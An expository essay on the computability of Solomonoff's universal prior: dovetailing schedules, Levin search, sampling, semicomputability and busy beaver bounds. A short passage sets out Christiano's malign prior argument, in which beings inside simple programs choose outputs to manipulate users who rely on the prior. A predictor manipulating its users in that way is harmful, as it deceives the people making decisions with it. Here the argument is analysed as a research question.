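# Can one computable program approximate the universal prior, and what does the answer mean for the malign prior argument?

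## What is the universal prior?

The universal prior assigns a probability to every finite string of zeros and ones. It is a prior in the Bayesian sense, meaning that a reasoner starts with these probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. Strings that short computer programs print get higher probabilities than strings that only long programs print. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in the 1964 paper "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" as a general method for predicting how any sequence of observations will continue, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior.

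The restriction to zeros and ones loses little generality, because binary code can hold any record of observations. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that classification, regression and concept learning can all be restated as problems of continuing a sequence. They argue that Solomonoff's method comes close to solving the old problem of how to reason from the past to the future. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, works through the same mathematics and concludes that no universal method of prediction exists. The two works largely agree on the theorems but disagree about their significance.

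### Programs, machines and coin tosses

A program is a finite list of instructions, which a computer stores as a string of bits, and its length is the number of bits. The computers in this theory are Turing machines, which are idealised devices with unlimited memory and time. Some programs halt on such a machine, meaning that they finish and stop. Others run forever, either productively (print 0, then start again) or to no purpose (search for a number that does not exist). The halting problem is the task of telling, for any given program, whether it will ever halt. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does, but a program that has run for a million years without halting may still halt later.

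A universal machine can run any program it is given as input. More exactly, its input has two parts, a header that describes another machine and then the input for that machine. The header has to mark its own end, because a tape of plain bits has no gap between the parts. For example, the header can start with a code for its own length. A computer with a Python interpreter is universal in this sense, if we ignore its memory limits.

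Solomonoff's prior requires a kind of machine called a monotone Turing machine. It reads its input and writes its output from left to right, one bit at a time. It can write and erase freely on a work tape, but it cannot erase or change a bit of output, so its output can only grow.

Suppose the input to a universal machine of this kind is a sequence of fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Many such inputs are gibberish and produce no output. Others happen to begin with a working program, and the machine prints that program's output. The universal prior of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output begins with x.

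The chance that the first n tosses spell out one particular program of n bits is 2 to the power −n, which is 1/8 for three bits and about one in a thousand for ten. Adding up these chances gives the formula

$$M(x)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of p, and the sum runs over the minimal inputs for x. An input p is minimal for x if the machine's output on p begins with x and no shorter initial piece of p has an output that does. Including only minimal inputs prevents double counting. For example, if the machine prints x after reading 10, it also prints x on the inputs 100 and 101, but the sequences of tosses that begin with 100 or 101 are already counted among those that begin with 10.

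Prediction is then a matter of division. Once the data x are in, the probability that the string y comes next is

$$M(y\mid x)=\frac{M(xy)}{M(x)}$$

Under the universal prior, the probability that y follows x is the share of coin-toss sequences producing x that go on to produce y. Updating by Bayes' rule removes the programs whose output contradicts the data and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

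### A machine with four programs

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, but a toy machine with four is enough to show the arithmetic. The toy machine prints nothing until it has read one of the four programs to the end, and it ignores any bits that follow.

| Program | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | prints 000... | 1/2 |
| 10 | prints 0101... | 1/4 |
| 110 | works silently for a million steps, then prints 0111... | 1/8 |
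| 111 | searches for an even number above 2 that is not a sum of two primes; prints 0110... if it finds one | 1/8 |

The search in the last row is for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. The conjecture was still open on 21 September 2026, when 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reported a proof of a weaker statement.

If the conjecture is true, 111 searches forever and prints nothing. Three programs then have output beginning with 0, so M(0) = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Two of them continue with a 1, so M(01) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. If the conjecture is false, 111 eventually finds its number and adds 1/8 to both sums, so M(0) = 1 and M(01) = 1/2. The probability that a 1 follows the first 0 is therefore 3/8 divided by 7/8, or 3/7, if the conjecture is true, and 1/2 if it is false.

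The million steps that program 110 runs without printing anything don't change any of these numbers, because M depends on a program's length and what it eventually prints, not on how long the printing takes.

This M is computable, even though nobody knows which pair of values is right. A function is computable if some program, given the input and a required accuracy, halts with an answer of that accuracy. One simple program has the values for a true conjecture built in, another has the values for a false one, and one of the two must be correct. A universal machine has infinitely many searches like 111 among its programs, too many for one program to have all their results built in, and its M is uncomputable.

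The toy machine is not universal, since it can run only four programs. It gives probability zero to every string that begins with 1 or with 001, and on such data the ratio M(xy)/M(x) is undefined because M(x) is zero. On a universal machine, some program prints each finite string, so M(x) is always above zero. The toy is easy to extend into a universal machine. The new machine reads one extra bit at the start, then acts as the toy if that bit is 0 and as some universal machine if it is 1. Its prior is half the toy's plus half the other machine's. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is now four bits long and has a weight of 1/16.

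### Semimeasures, mixtures and dominance

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, M(0) + M(1) for the toy machine is only 7/8, although the total probability is 1, because one run of tosses in eight leads to a machine that never prints. In an ordinary probability measure, the probabilities of x0 and x1 must add up to the probability of x. A semimeasure also assigns probabilities to strings, but it allows M(x0) + M(x1) to be less than M(x), and the probability of the empty string to be less than 1. The difference between M(x) and M(x0) + M(x1) is the probability that the output reaches x and then stops growing.

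Opinions differ on what the shortfall means. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* likens it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg replies that the binary sequence could encode the end of the universe like any other event, and he regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device that the mathematics needs. For a universal machine, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that M loses a positive fraction of its probability at every string. This happens because, for any program that prints x and continues, a second program runs the first until x is complete and then stops. The second program is longer by a header and a code for the length of x.

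The headers also explain why the prior deserves the name "universal". Sort the inputs of the universal machine by their headers. All the inputs with the header of machine number i together contribute 2 to the minus the length of that header, multiplied by the probability that machine i, fed with coin tosses of its own, prints x. Write ν_i(x) for that probability and h_i for the header's length, and the sum becomes

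$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-h_i}\,\nu_i(x)$$

M is therefore a weighted average, or mixture, of the semimeasures ν_i of all monotone machines. A semimeasure is lower semicomputable if some program prints increasingly accurate lower bounds that converge to each of its values. The program need not indicate how close the bounds are. Apart from their values on the empty string, the lower semicomputable semimeasures are exactly those that some monotone machine produces from coin tosses.

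Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous around 1970, defined a universal prior as a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, each with a positive weight. Mathematicians had long known that the two definitions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues showed that they define exactly the same class of priors, again with the empty string left out. The formula above gives one half of the proof, since it turns any prior from random programs into a mixture. For the other half, they build a universal machine to match a given mixture, assigning each semimeasure a set of headers whose coin-toss probabilities add up to its weight.

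A prior M dominates another prior ν if it gives every string x at least a fixed positive fraction c of the probability that ν gives it, so that M(x) ≥ c·ν(x). The mixture M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure because each one has a term in the sum and no term is negative, so M(x) is at least as large as any single term. For a machine with a 100-bit header, c is 2^−100. This is tiny, but it stays the same however long x is, and most of the theory depends on that.

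Dominance alone does not define the class. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure and alter it so that 0 and 1 each have probability exactly 1/2 as the first bit. The result is still dominant, but no universal machine can generate it because it has no leak at the first bit.

Strictly speaking, "the" universal prior is a family of priors, one for each universal machine. Any two members dominate each other, so for two fixed machines, the probabilities they assign to any string differ by at most a constant factor. Sterkenburg warns against taking much comfort from this, because for a fixed string, the ratio between the two probabilities can be made as large as one likes by varying the machines. The universal machine with the toy inside it is a mild case, since it gives at least a quarter of its probability to the sequence 000... only because it was built that way.

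### Convergence

Solomonoff's central result is about data from a computable source, meaning a probability measure μ whose values some program can compute to any required accuracy. Examples are a coin that lands heads one time in three and a sequence with no chance in it, such as the binary digits of π. He proved that if μ generates the data, then, with μ-probability 1, M's predictions for the next bit converge to those of μ as the data grow. ("With μ-probability 1" means that the sequences on which this fails have total probability zero under μ.) M does not have to be given μ, or even a short list of candidates.

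For deterministic sources, the proof is short. If a program prints an infinite sequence of bits, the measure for that sequence gives probability 1 to every initial segment. By dominance, M therefore gives every initial segment at least a positive constant c, however long the segment is. The value of M on the first n bits is the product of the probabilities M gave each bit, given the bits before it. If infinitely many of these probabilities were below 0.99, the product would approach zero and fall below c. So from some point on they are all at least 0.99, and the same argument works for any other threshold below 1.

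Suppose that the toy machine's data is 0101... and that the search for a counterexample never succeeds. M assigns the bits that arrive probabilities of 7/8, then 3/7, then 2/3, and after that always 1. Their product is 1/4, the weight of program 10. In general, if a sequence has a program of weight 2 to the power −k, M assigns a probability below one half to at most k of its bits. A sequence with a program of 100 bits therefore has at most 100 such bits, though the theorem doesn't determine when they occur.

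For sources that involve chance, Sterkenburg derives convergence from dominance using a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The proof uses only dominance, which any choice of positive weights in the mixture would supply. Sterkenburg therefore finds it unclear what the prior's preference for simplicity adds, although admirers often present the prior as a vindication of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations, because it gives short programs more weight. The convergence result also doesn't cover data from a source that no program can compute, and mathematics can't settle whether nature contains such sources.

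### The two questions

No program computes M, so anyone who wants to predict with it has to use a program that approximates it. In the discussion under the 2024 post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, its pseudonymous author, nostalgebraist, asked why a single Turing machine should be able to approximate the prior arbitrarily well, when the prior involves running every Turing machine at once.

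The doubt arose from the malign prior argument, which Paul Christiano set out in a 2016 blog post. He argued that, on data people use for important decisions, much of M's weight may lie with simple programs whose inhabitants choose the output to influence whoever relies on M. Beings inside a program can carry out only computable reasoning, and the same is true of any user whose world they can simulate. The other question is whether Christiano's argument still holds if neither the beings nor the user can use M itself.

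## What does it cost one program to run all programs?

M(x) is a sum over programs, and the only general way to find out what a program prints is to run it. A single program that approximates M from its definition therefore has to run all the others, and there are infinitely many of them. If it runs them one at a time, in order of length, the first program that never halts blocks all the later ones. On the toy machine with four programs, program 0 prints zeros forever, so the machine never gets to program 10.

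The machine could stop running program 0 once it has printed as many bits as x contains, since its later output makes no difference to M(x). This works for any program that keeps printing, but not for program 111. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, 111 never prints anything, and the machine never reaches the programs after it in the list. The machine would have to recognise such programs to skip them, and a general method for doing so would solve the halting problem.

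If the machine runs each program for a thousand steps and then moves on, no program can block the ones after it. But program 110, which runs for a million steps before printing anything, would be counted as printing nothing. A limit of two million steps would be enough for 110, but not for a program that first prints after three million. Any fixed limit has this problem, so the machine has to keep raising the limit for the programs it has already started while it also starts new ones.

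### Taking turns

Dovetailing does this by running the programs in turns, which are equal in the simplest version. In round 1 the machine runs program 1 for one step, in round 2 it runs programs 1 and 2 for one step each, and in round n it runs the first n programs for one step each. Program k therefore takes its t-th step in round k + t − 1. The first n rounds take n(n+1)/2 steps altogether, so the machine reaches every round after finitely many steps, and every step of every program eventually happens.

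With equal turns, each program's share of the machine shrinks as more programs join, so the longer a program runs, the greater its slowdown. Program 1 reaches its millionth step when the machine has taken about 500 billion steps, a slowdown by a factor of 500,000. By its ten-millionth step, the factor is five million.

*A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a version without this defect. The first program runs on every second step, the second on every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so program k gets a fixed share 2^−k of the steps. Schmidhuber later named this dovetailer SIMPLE. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), if program k prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps, SIMPLE prints them in at most 2^(k+1)·f(n) steps, where the factor 2^(k+1) is the same for every n.

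However, the factor depends on the program's position in the list, and positions grow very quickly with program length. If the list contains all bit strings in order of length, starting with the empty one, the first string of 20 bits is number 1,048,576. SIMPLE gives it one step in every 2^1,048,576, a number with more than 315,000 digits.

### Shares by length

Levin's weighting makes a program's share depend on its length instead. Schmidhuber's version of it, an algorithm with the name FAST, works in phases. In phase i, the machine runs every program of length l up to i for 2^(i−l) steps. Then it throws the unfinished runs away and starts phase i + 1 from the beginning. On the toy machine the allotments look like this:

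| Phase | Program 0 | Program 10 | Program 110 | Program 111 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 23 | 4,194,304 | 2,097,152 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 8,388,608 |

Program 110 finishes its million silent steps in phase 23. By then the machine has taken nearly 16 million steps, including those in earlier phases.

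Phase i takes at most 2^i steps on this machine because no program begins with another program. The weights 2^−l are therefore the probabilities of mutually exclusive coin-toss results, so they add up to at most 1. A universal monotone machine may read another input bit at any moment, so it is less clear where a program ends. The same bound holds there if the machine splits a run in two whenever the run needs another bit, gives one copy a 0 and the other a 1, and divides the remaining time equally between them.

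Now take any program of length l that needs t steps to print x. It finishes in the first phase that allots it at least t steps, so in the first phase i with 2^(i−l) ≥ t. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

$$i\ \ge\ l+\log_2 t$$

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) state in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* that a program prints x in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The Levin complexity of x, written Kt(x), is the smallest value of that sum over all programs that print x.

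Rounding up to a whole phase adds less than 1 to i, so phase i costs less than 2·2^l·t steps. All the phases before it together cost less than phase i does, because each phase is about twice as long as the one before. The total is therefore below

$$4\cdot 2^{l}\cdot t$$

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the factor as 2^(l+1), half as large, which leaves out the rounding.

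Starting again in every phase only doubles the running time. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a later paper by Schmidhuber, similarly observes that roughly half of the total time in Levin's method goes into the last and largest time limit. Starting again also removes the need to store unfinished runs. A dovetailer that stores them all on a Turing machine's tape spends more and more of its time moving between them. The step counts for SIMPLE do not include this time.

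A commenter under nostalgebraist's post proposed a simpler scheme: run all programs shorter than n bits for m steps each, and let both numbers grow. This also runs every program eventually, but the computing time depends heavily on how m and n grow. If they grow together, no program reaches its t-th step until the machine is also running about 2^t others for t steps each. For a program that needs a thousand steps, 2^t has 302 digits. In December 2000, a correspondent on a mailing list suggested a similar scheme to Schmidhuber, with 2^i steps in phase i for every program of up to 2^i bits. He replied that FAST, unlike this scheme, computes each bit of a universe as quickly as the fastest algorithm for that universe, up to a constant factor.

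### Fixed for each program, unbounded across programs

Under Levin's weighting, a 20-bit program gets one step in 1,048,576, and a 100-bit program gets one in about 1.3 × 10^30. On a computer that takes 10^18 steps a second, the 20-bit program would run at nearly a trillion steps a second, while the 100-bit program would average one step every 40,000 years. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* cites a physical limit of 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of computer. A one-kilogram machine running at that limit would take about 50 years to reach phase 200, the first in which a 200-bit program (the length of 25 characters of ordinary text) gets any time.

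In a footnote to the discussion, nostalgebraist granted that one machine can run all the others, but only with slowdowns that grow without bound from one machine to the next. He argued that such a machine never has all the outputs ready at the finite time when somebody needs them to make a decision.

He is right about this, and a cleverer schedule wouldn't help. The shares of one machine's time cannot add up to more than 1. At most a million programs can each get a millionth of the time, so infinitely many get less, and the same is true for any other number. By the end of phase i, FAST has started only the programs of up to i bits. About half of all bit strings up to that length have exactly i bits, and FAST has run those for only a single step each.

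But the factor by which any particular program is slowed doesn't grow as the program runs or as the machine starts others. A 20-bit program that would take an hour on its own takes a few million hours under FAST, and one that would take ten hours on its own takes about ten times that.

The programs that wait longest also have the least weight in M, a difference that a simple count of programs ignores. M gives a program of length l the weight 2^−l, which is exactly its share of the machine's time. A 100-bit program that has barely started can therefore add at most 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31, to M(x).

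This is only limited comfort, for two reasons. First, a short program can be extremely slow. If program 110 ran silently for 10^1000 steps instead of a million, its weight would still be 1/8, and no practical amount of dovetailing would reveal what it prints. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, obtain rising lower bounds on M(x) by adding each program's weight once it has printed x, but whether these totals converge to M(x) is a separate question from how fast the programs run. Second, M(x) may itself be tiny. After a lot of data, every program that still fits might be at least 100 bits long. Prediction then divides one small number by another, and the programs that have hardly started determine the result.

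### Levin's universal search

Levin designed this schedule for search problems, such as splitting 8,633 into two smaller factors. Finding the factors takes some work, but checking a proposed answer like 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Universal search runs all programs with the shares described above, checks whatever they print, and stops at the first correct answer. If the best factoring program has l bits and needs t steps, including the check, universal search needs fewer than 4·2^l·t steps. The factor 4·2^l depends on the program, not on the number to be split. So universal search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor, even if nobody knows which program is best.

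*Algorithmic Information Theory*, Marcus Hutter's short guide to the field, introduces the idea with two algorithms. Running both at half speed and taking the first answer takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. The guide adds that a search over all programs has to check every output, because some programs never halt and others just print "Hello World". *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) includes checking time in each program's allotment and modifies the method for tasks that involve chance, since the usual version assumes fast verification. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), which adapts Levin's guarantees from Turing machines to large language models, also assumes an oracle that can verify a solution.

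A search ends at the first success, but we can't check whether the sum that defines M(x) is complete. Even after a thousand programs have printed x, another may print it later and add its weight to the total.

A dovetailer can print a correct answer without identifying it, as an example from Schmidhuber shows. The number Ω is the probability that a universal machine halts when its input is a sequence of coin tosses. Gregory Chaitin showed that the time needed to compute the first n bits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of n. FAST nevertheless prints those n bits within about n·2^n steps, because by then it has printed every n-bit string, but nothing in its output marks the correct one.

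Even where checking is easy, the constant factor is a serious obstacle to using universal search. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* attributes the method's limited practical use to this factor, and Hutter's guide describes universal search as inapplicable in this form for the same reason. Hutter also found an algorithm that removes both the multiplicative constant and the need for checking. It considers only programs that provably solve the problem, but its additive constant is even larger.

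In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, a paper based on a 2021 talk, Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and people still prove Fermat's Theorem, so brains must contain some efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. The programming language matters a lot, because every bit it wastes doubles the search time. Levin suspects that brains have an economical language built in, though he says this is just a feeling. His argument gives no figure for the constant of any actual universal machine. He leaves open the formal question of whether a hard search problem can have an algorithm that no other algorithm beats by a factor of ten, even on an infinite subset of the instances.

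### Running one program at random

Sampling from M doesn't require this scheduling. M is the distribution of the universal machine's output when its input bits are coin tosses, so running the machine and tossing a coin each time it reads a bit gives an exact sample. The machine runs only one program, at full speed.

Another commenter under nostalgebraist's post called this a clear sense in which a computable world can use the universal prior. Nostalgebraist doubted that it would help, and the commenter largely agreed, because a predictor needs conditional probabilities and these samples are of little use for estimating them. He compared the difficulty to that of computing the normalising factor in Bayesian statistics.

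The direct way to estimate a conditional probability is rejection sampling. To predict what follows the data x, this method draws programs at random, discards each one whose output does not begin with x, and records how the outputs of the survivors continue. The chance that a draw produces x is M(x), so finding the first survivor takes 1/M(x) draws on average. If M(x) is 2^−100, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 draws. Each survivor gives only one possible continuation, like a single toss of a coin of unknown bias. Estimating the probability of the next bit with a standard error of one percentage point can take 2,500 survivors.

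Each further bit of noise in the data doubles the average number of draws, because M(x) is roughly 2^−n for n bits without any pattern. If the data have a short program of l bits, M(x) is at least 2^−l, so sampling takes at most 2^l draws on average. FAST slows the program down by the same factor of 2^l, because dovetailing gives it only a small share of the time. Sampling runs the program at full speed but very rarely draws it.

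Rejection also has the problem that made sequential running fail. The user can discard a run as soon as it prints a wrong bit and accept it once it has printed all of x. But a run may print the first half of x correctly and then stop printing, and no general test can tell whether it will continue or has stalled for good. M loses some of its probability to such stalled runs at every string, so a user who waits for each run to finish before starting the next will eventually wait forever.

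A time limit keeps the sampler from hanging but changes the distribution it samples from. If the toy machine runs each draw for at most a thousand steps, programs 110 and 111 never print, and the probability of a 1 after the first 0 is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3, instead of the 3/7 or 1/2 that M gives.

Schmidhuber's algorithm GUESS chooses its step limit at random. It tosses a coin until heads comes up and, if that takes i tosses, sets a budget of 2^i steps. Each time the program reads an input bit, GUESS picks that bit by a coin toss and halves the budget. Every run ends, but the expected running time is infinite because a budget of 2^i steps has probability 2^−i. The outputs follow Schmidhuber's speed prior, which penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. He wanted that penalty, and in *The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) he objects that M gives high probability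 to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

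## Does running all programs converge to the universal prior?

A dovetailer can keep a running estimate of M(x), starting at zero. Whenever a run has printed all of x after reading l bits of input, the dovetailer adds 2^−l to the estimate and stops that run, so that only minimal inputs count.

The estimate never falls, because every addition is positive. It never exceeds M(x), because every addition is one of the terms in the sum that defines M(x). It also gets arbitrarily close to M(x). For example, because the terms have a finite total, some finite set of programs contributes a total within 0.001 of M(x). Each of these programs prints x after finitely many steps, and dovetailing reaches every step of every program. Once the slowest of them has printed x, the estimate stays within 0.001 of M(x).

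One program can do this for every string x, which is what it means for M to be lower semicomputable. But the proof only shows that a good enough stage exists. To find that stage, we would have to know which programs belong to the finite set.

### The toy machine over time

On the toy machine with four programs, the estimates go through two stages for certain and possibly a third.

| Programs that have printed 0 and the next bit | Estimate of M(0) | Estimate of M(00) | Estimate of M(01) | Probability of 1 after 0 |
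|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 0, 10 and 110 | 7/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/7 |
| all four (only if Goldbach's conjecture is false) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The three totals never fall, but predictions can rise or fall. The probability of a 1 after the first 0 rises from 1/3 to 3/7, and the probability of another 0 falls from 2/3 to 4/7. The second probability is M(00)/M(0), which falls because M(0) has grown and M(00) has not. On a machine with more programs, the same prediction can rise and fall many times, because each late program raises the probability of the bit it prints.

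Nothing in the output marks a stage as final. If the machine uses FAST as its dovetailer, the prediction stays at 1/3 for more than eight million steps before program 110 changes it to 3/7, where it stays for as long as program 111 keeps searching. If the conjecture is true, 3/7 is the correct value. If the smallest counterexample has a thousand digits, the correct value is 1/2, but the machine still outputs 3/7 for longer than anyone could wait.

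### Can the user tell how close the estimate is?

Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, calls functions "estimable" if they are computable in the sense used so far. A function is estimable exactly when one program prints rising lower bounds that converge to its value and another prints falling upper bounds that converge to it. A machine can then run both programs until the bounds are as close as the user requires. M has such lower bounds but, as Hutter notes, is not estimable, so no program prints upper bounds that converge to it.

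In the 2024 discussion, a commenter reminded nostalgebraist that M is lower semicomputable, so a single Turing machine converges to it from below. Nostalgebraist doubted that this helps much. He pointed out that M is not estimable in Hutter's sense, so at any finite time the machine's output could be arbitrarily bad for the user's purposes, and the user could not tell. He allowed that this might matter less than he thought. The commenter mostly agreed with him.

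His objection is slightly too strong for the toy machine, because the user can work out a range for the answer. Before program 110 prints, the silent programs 110 and 111 have a combined weight of 1/4. If both printed 00, the probability of a 1 after the first 0 would be 1/4, and if both printed 01, it would be 1/2, so the answer lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Once 110 has printed, the range narrows to between 3/8 and 1/2. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the range never narrows further.

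Nostalgebraist is right about long and noisy data, because the range can be useless on a universal machine. Suppose that M(x) is 2^−100 for the data x, and that runs with a combined weight of one thousandth have not printed anything yet. As far as the user knows, all of these runs might go on to print x followed by a 1, or all might print x followed by a 0. Either would make that next bit almost certain, so the range for the prediction covers nearly everything from 0 to 1. More computing doesn't remove the problem, because a fixed positive share of M's probability belongs to runs that never print anything, and the user can't always tell these from slow ones.

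Another participant, defending the malign prior argument, said from memory that a single Turing machine definitely can't approximate M arbitrarily well. This concedes too much, because one machine does get arbitrarily close to M(x) for every x. However, it can't take a desired accuracy and return a value guaranteed to be that accurate.

### Why M is not estimable

If a program could compute just the number M(1) to any accuracy, it could solve the halting problem. The proof uses a machine that reads a program, runs it, and prints a 1 if the program halts. Each program must mark its own end so that the machine stops reading there. A universal machine can imitate this machine using a header of h bits, so every halting program of l bits adds 2^−(h+l) to M(1).

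If a program could compute M(1) to any desired accuracy, we could use it to decide whether any given program of l bits halts. We would run the dovetailer until its estimate was less than 2^−(h+l) below M(1), computing M(1) accurately enough to recognise when that happened. If the l-bit program hadn't halted by then, it never would, because its weight would push the estimate above M(1). This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no program computes M(1). Leike and Hutter give a different proof that M is uncomputable, using a sequence that contradicts M's predictions at every bit.

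The weights of all the halting programs add up to the halting probability Ω, so M(1) includes a copy of Ω scaled down by 2^−h. *m-sophistication* (2010) states that, for a close relative of Ω, the first n + c bits are enough to decide whether any program shorter than n bits halts, for some constant c. In *Meta Math! The Quest for Omega*, Gregory Chaitin approximates Ω by running every program of up to N bits for N seconds and adding 1/2^k for each program of k bits that halts. These values rise to Ω as N grows, but he calls this a rather weak kind of convergence because we can never know how close we are.

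### Busy beavers

By the same reasoning, once the estimate of M(1) is within 2^−(h+l) of the true value, every l-bit program that will ever halt has already halted. The wait for this accuracy is therefore at least as long as the longest run of any such program. Bienvenu and Shen (2011), in *Random semicomputable reals revisited*, prove a similar result for every computable series of non-negative fractions that adds up to a halting probability. Getting within 2^−m of the sum takes at least as many terms as the longest-running halting program of m − c bits takes steps, where c is again a constant.

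Tibor Radó introduced these longest running times in 1962 as an example of an uncomputable function. He measured the size of a machine by its number of states, which are roughly the lines in its table of instructions. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. If some computable function were always at least as large as S(n), a program could use it to solve the halting problem. The program would run a machine with n states for the number of steps given by the function, and a machine still running at the end would never halt. Radó also proved the stronger result, which *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) emphasises, that S(n) is larger than any given computable function for every n beyond some point.

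The five-state case shows that a lower bound can be exact for decades before anyone knows it. The *BB(6)* page on the wiki of bbchallenge, an online collaboration, dates the discovery of a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps to September 1989. Nobody found one that ran longer before halting, but several machines were still running and might have done so. A 2024 proof established that none of them would. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, 2025) describe how they decided whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts and checked the argument with the proof assistant Coq.

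For six states, there are only lower bounds. The first in the wiki's list is 436, from 1964. By 2022 the bound was already too large to write out in ordinary decimal notation, and Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one contributor beat it twice within nine days in June 2025. The wiki names this contributor as mxdys and gives the current bound as

$$S(6)>10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 8.10$$

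The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10^10. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of the second is a third tower of about eight tens. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list still had 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones only once. The wiki describes one machine, Antihydra, as especially hard. Deciding whether it halts would require solving a problem similar to Collatz's, which is about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

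The bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports a larger machine, with 372 states, that never halts, although the usual axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute this. Those axioms therefore can't determine S(372), because if they could, one could prove that the machine never halts by running it for one step more than S(372).

### Programs shorter than n, run for m steps

One commenter proposed running every program shorter than n bits for m steps, arguing that these programs cover more of the total weight as n grows. Whether the proposal works depends on what we expect it to do.

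For any fixed string x, the estimates converge to M(x) as long as both n and m grow without limit, even if m grows very slowly. This is because every program that prints x eventually gets on the list and has enough steps to finish. Chaitin's method for Ω is the case where n = m.

But we may also want stage n to include every program shorter than n bits that will ever print x. Then m must be at least as large as the longest running time of these programs, so it must outgrow every computable function of n, and no program can choose it. If a program does choose m, some of the short programs will be missing at each stage. The estimates still converge, but no computable bound on the error at stage n shrinks to zero, because such a bound would make M estimable.

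Being willing to miss a small share of the programs helps a little. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, write BB(n) for the longest running time of any halting program of up to n bits. Finding every program that halts requires running each for BB(n) steps. Roughly BB(k) steps are enough to find all but about one in 2^k, although k is only accurate up to logarithmic terms. For example, after all programs of up to 100 bits have run for BB(50) steps each, about 2^50 of those that will eventually halt are still running. This is a tiny share of the roughly 2^100 programs, but BB(50) is itself a busy beaver number. Halving the missed share raises k by about one, and the necessary time still grows faster than every computable function of k.

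### Predictions are harder to approximate than M

The predicted probability that y follows x is the ratio M(xy)/M(x). A program can compute lower bounds that converge to M(xy) and M(x), but a lower bound on the ratio also requires an upper bound on M(x). Leike and Hutter worked out what a program can still compute about this ratio and about two common variants of M.

| Quantity | What a program can print |
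|---|---|
| M(x) | lower bounds that rise to the value |
| M(y given x) | guesses that converge to the value, but may rise and fall |
| M after Solomonoff's normalisation | guesses that converge to the value, but may rise and fall |
| M without the programs that print only finitely many bits | for some universal machines, not even guesses that converge |

Functions in the second and third rows are limit computable. Leike and Hutter compare a program for such a function to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. If the program has run for long enough, the answer is close to the correct one, but the user doesn't know how long is enough.

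They also prove that no program can print rising lower bounds that converge to M's conditional probabilities. The proof uses an infinite sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, but M infinitely often gives the repeated bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. An earlier theorem shows that such a sequence exists, and it isn't computable, so it doesn't contradict Solomonoff's convergence result. Suppose the conditional probabilities were lower semicomputable. Then we could define a new semimeasure that copies M's predictions for the odd-numbered bits and is certain that each even-numbered bit repeats the one before. It would be lower semicomputable, so M would dominate it. But on this sequence, the ratio of M's probability to the new semimeasure's shrinks by at least a fixed factor infinitely many times, so it falls to zero, which contradicts dominance.

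Solomonoff's normalisation removes the shortfall that makes M a semimeasure. It sets the probability of the empty string to 1 and then divides up the probability at every bit a:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(xa)=M_{\text{norm}}(x)\,\frac{M(xa)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

On the toy machine, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, M(0) is 7/8 and M(1) is 0, so the normalised probability that the first bit is 0 is 1. The normalised prior is never smaller than M, so it dominates everything that M dominates and predicts just as well. But the estimate of the sum in the denominator rises over time, so no program can print lower bounds that converge to the normalised prior.

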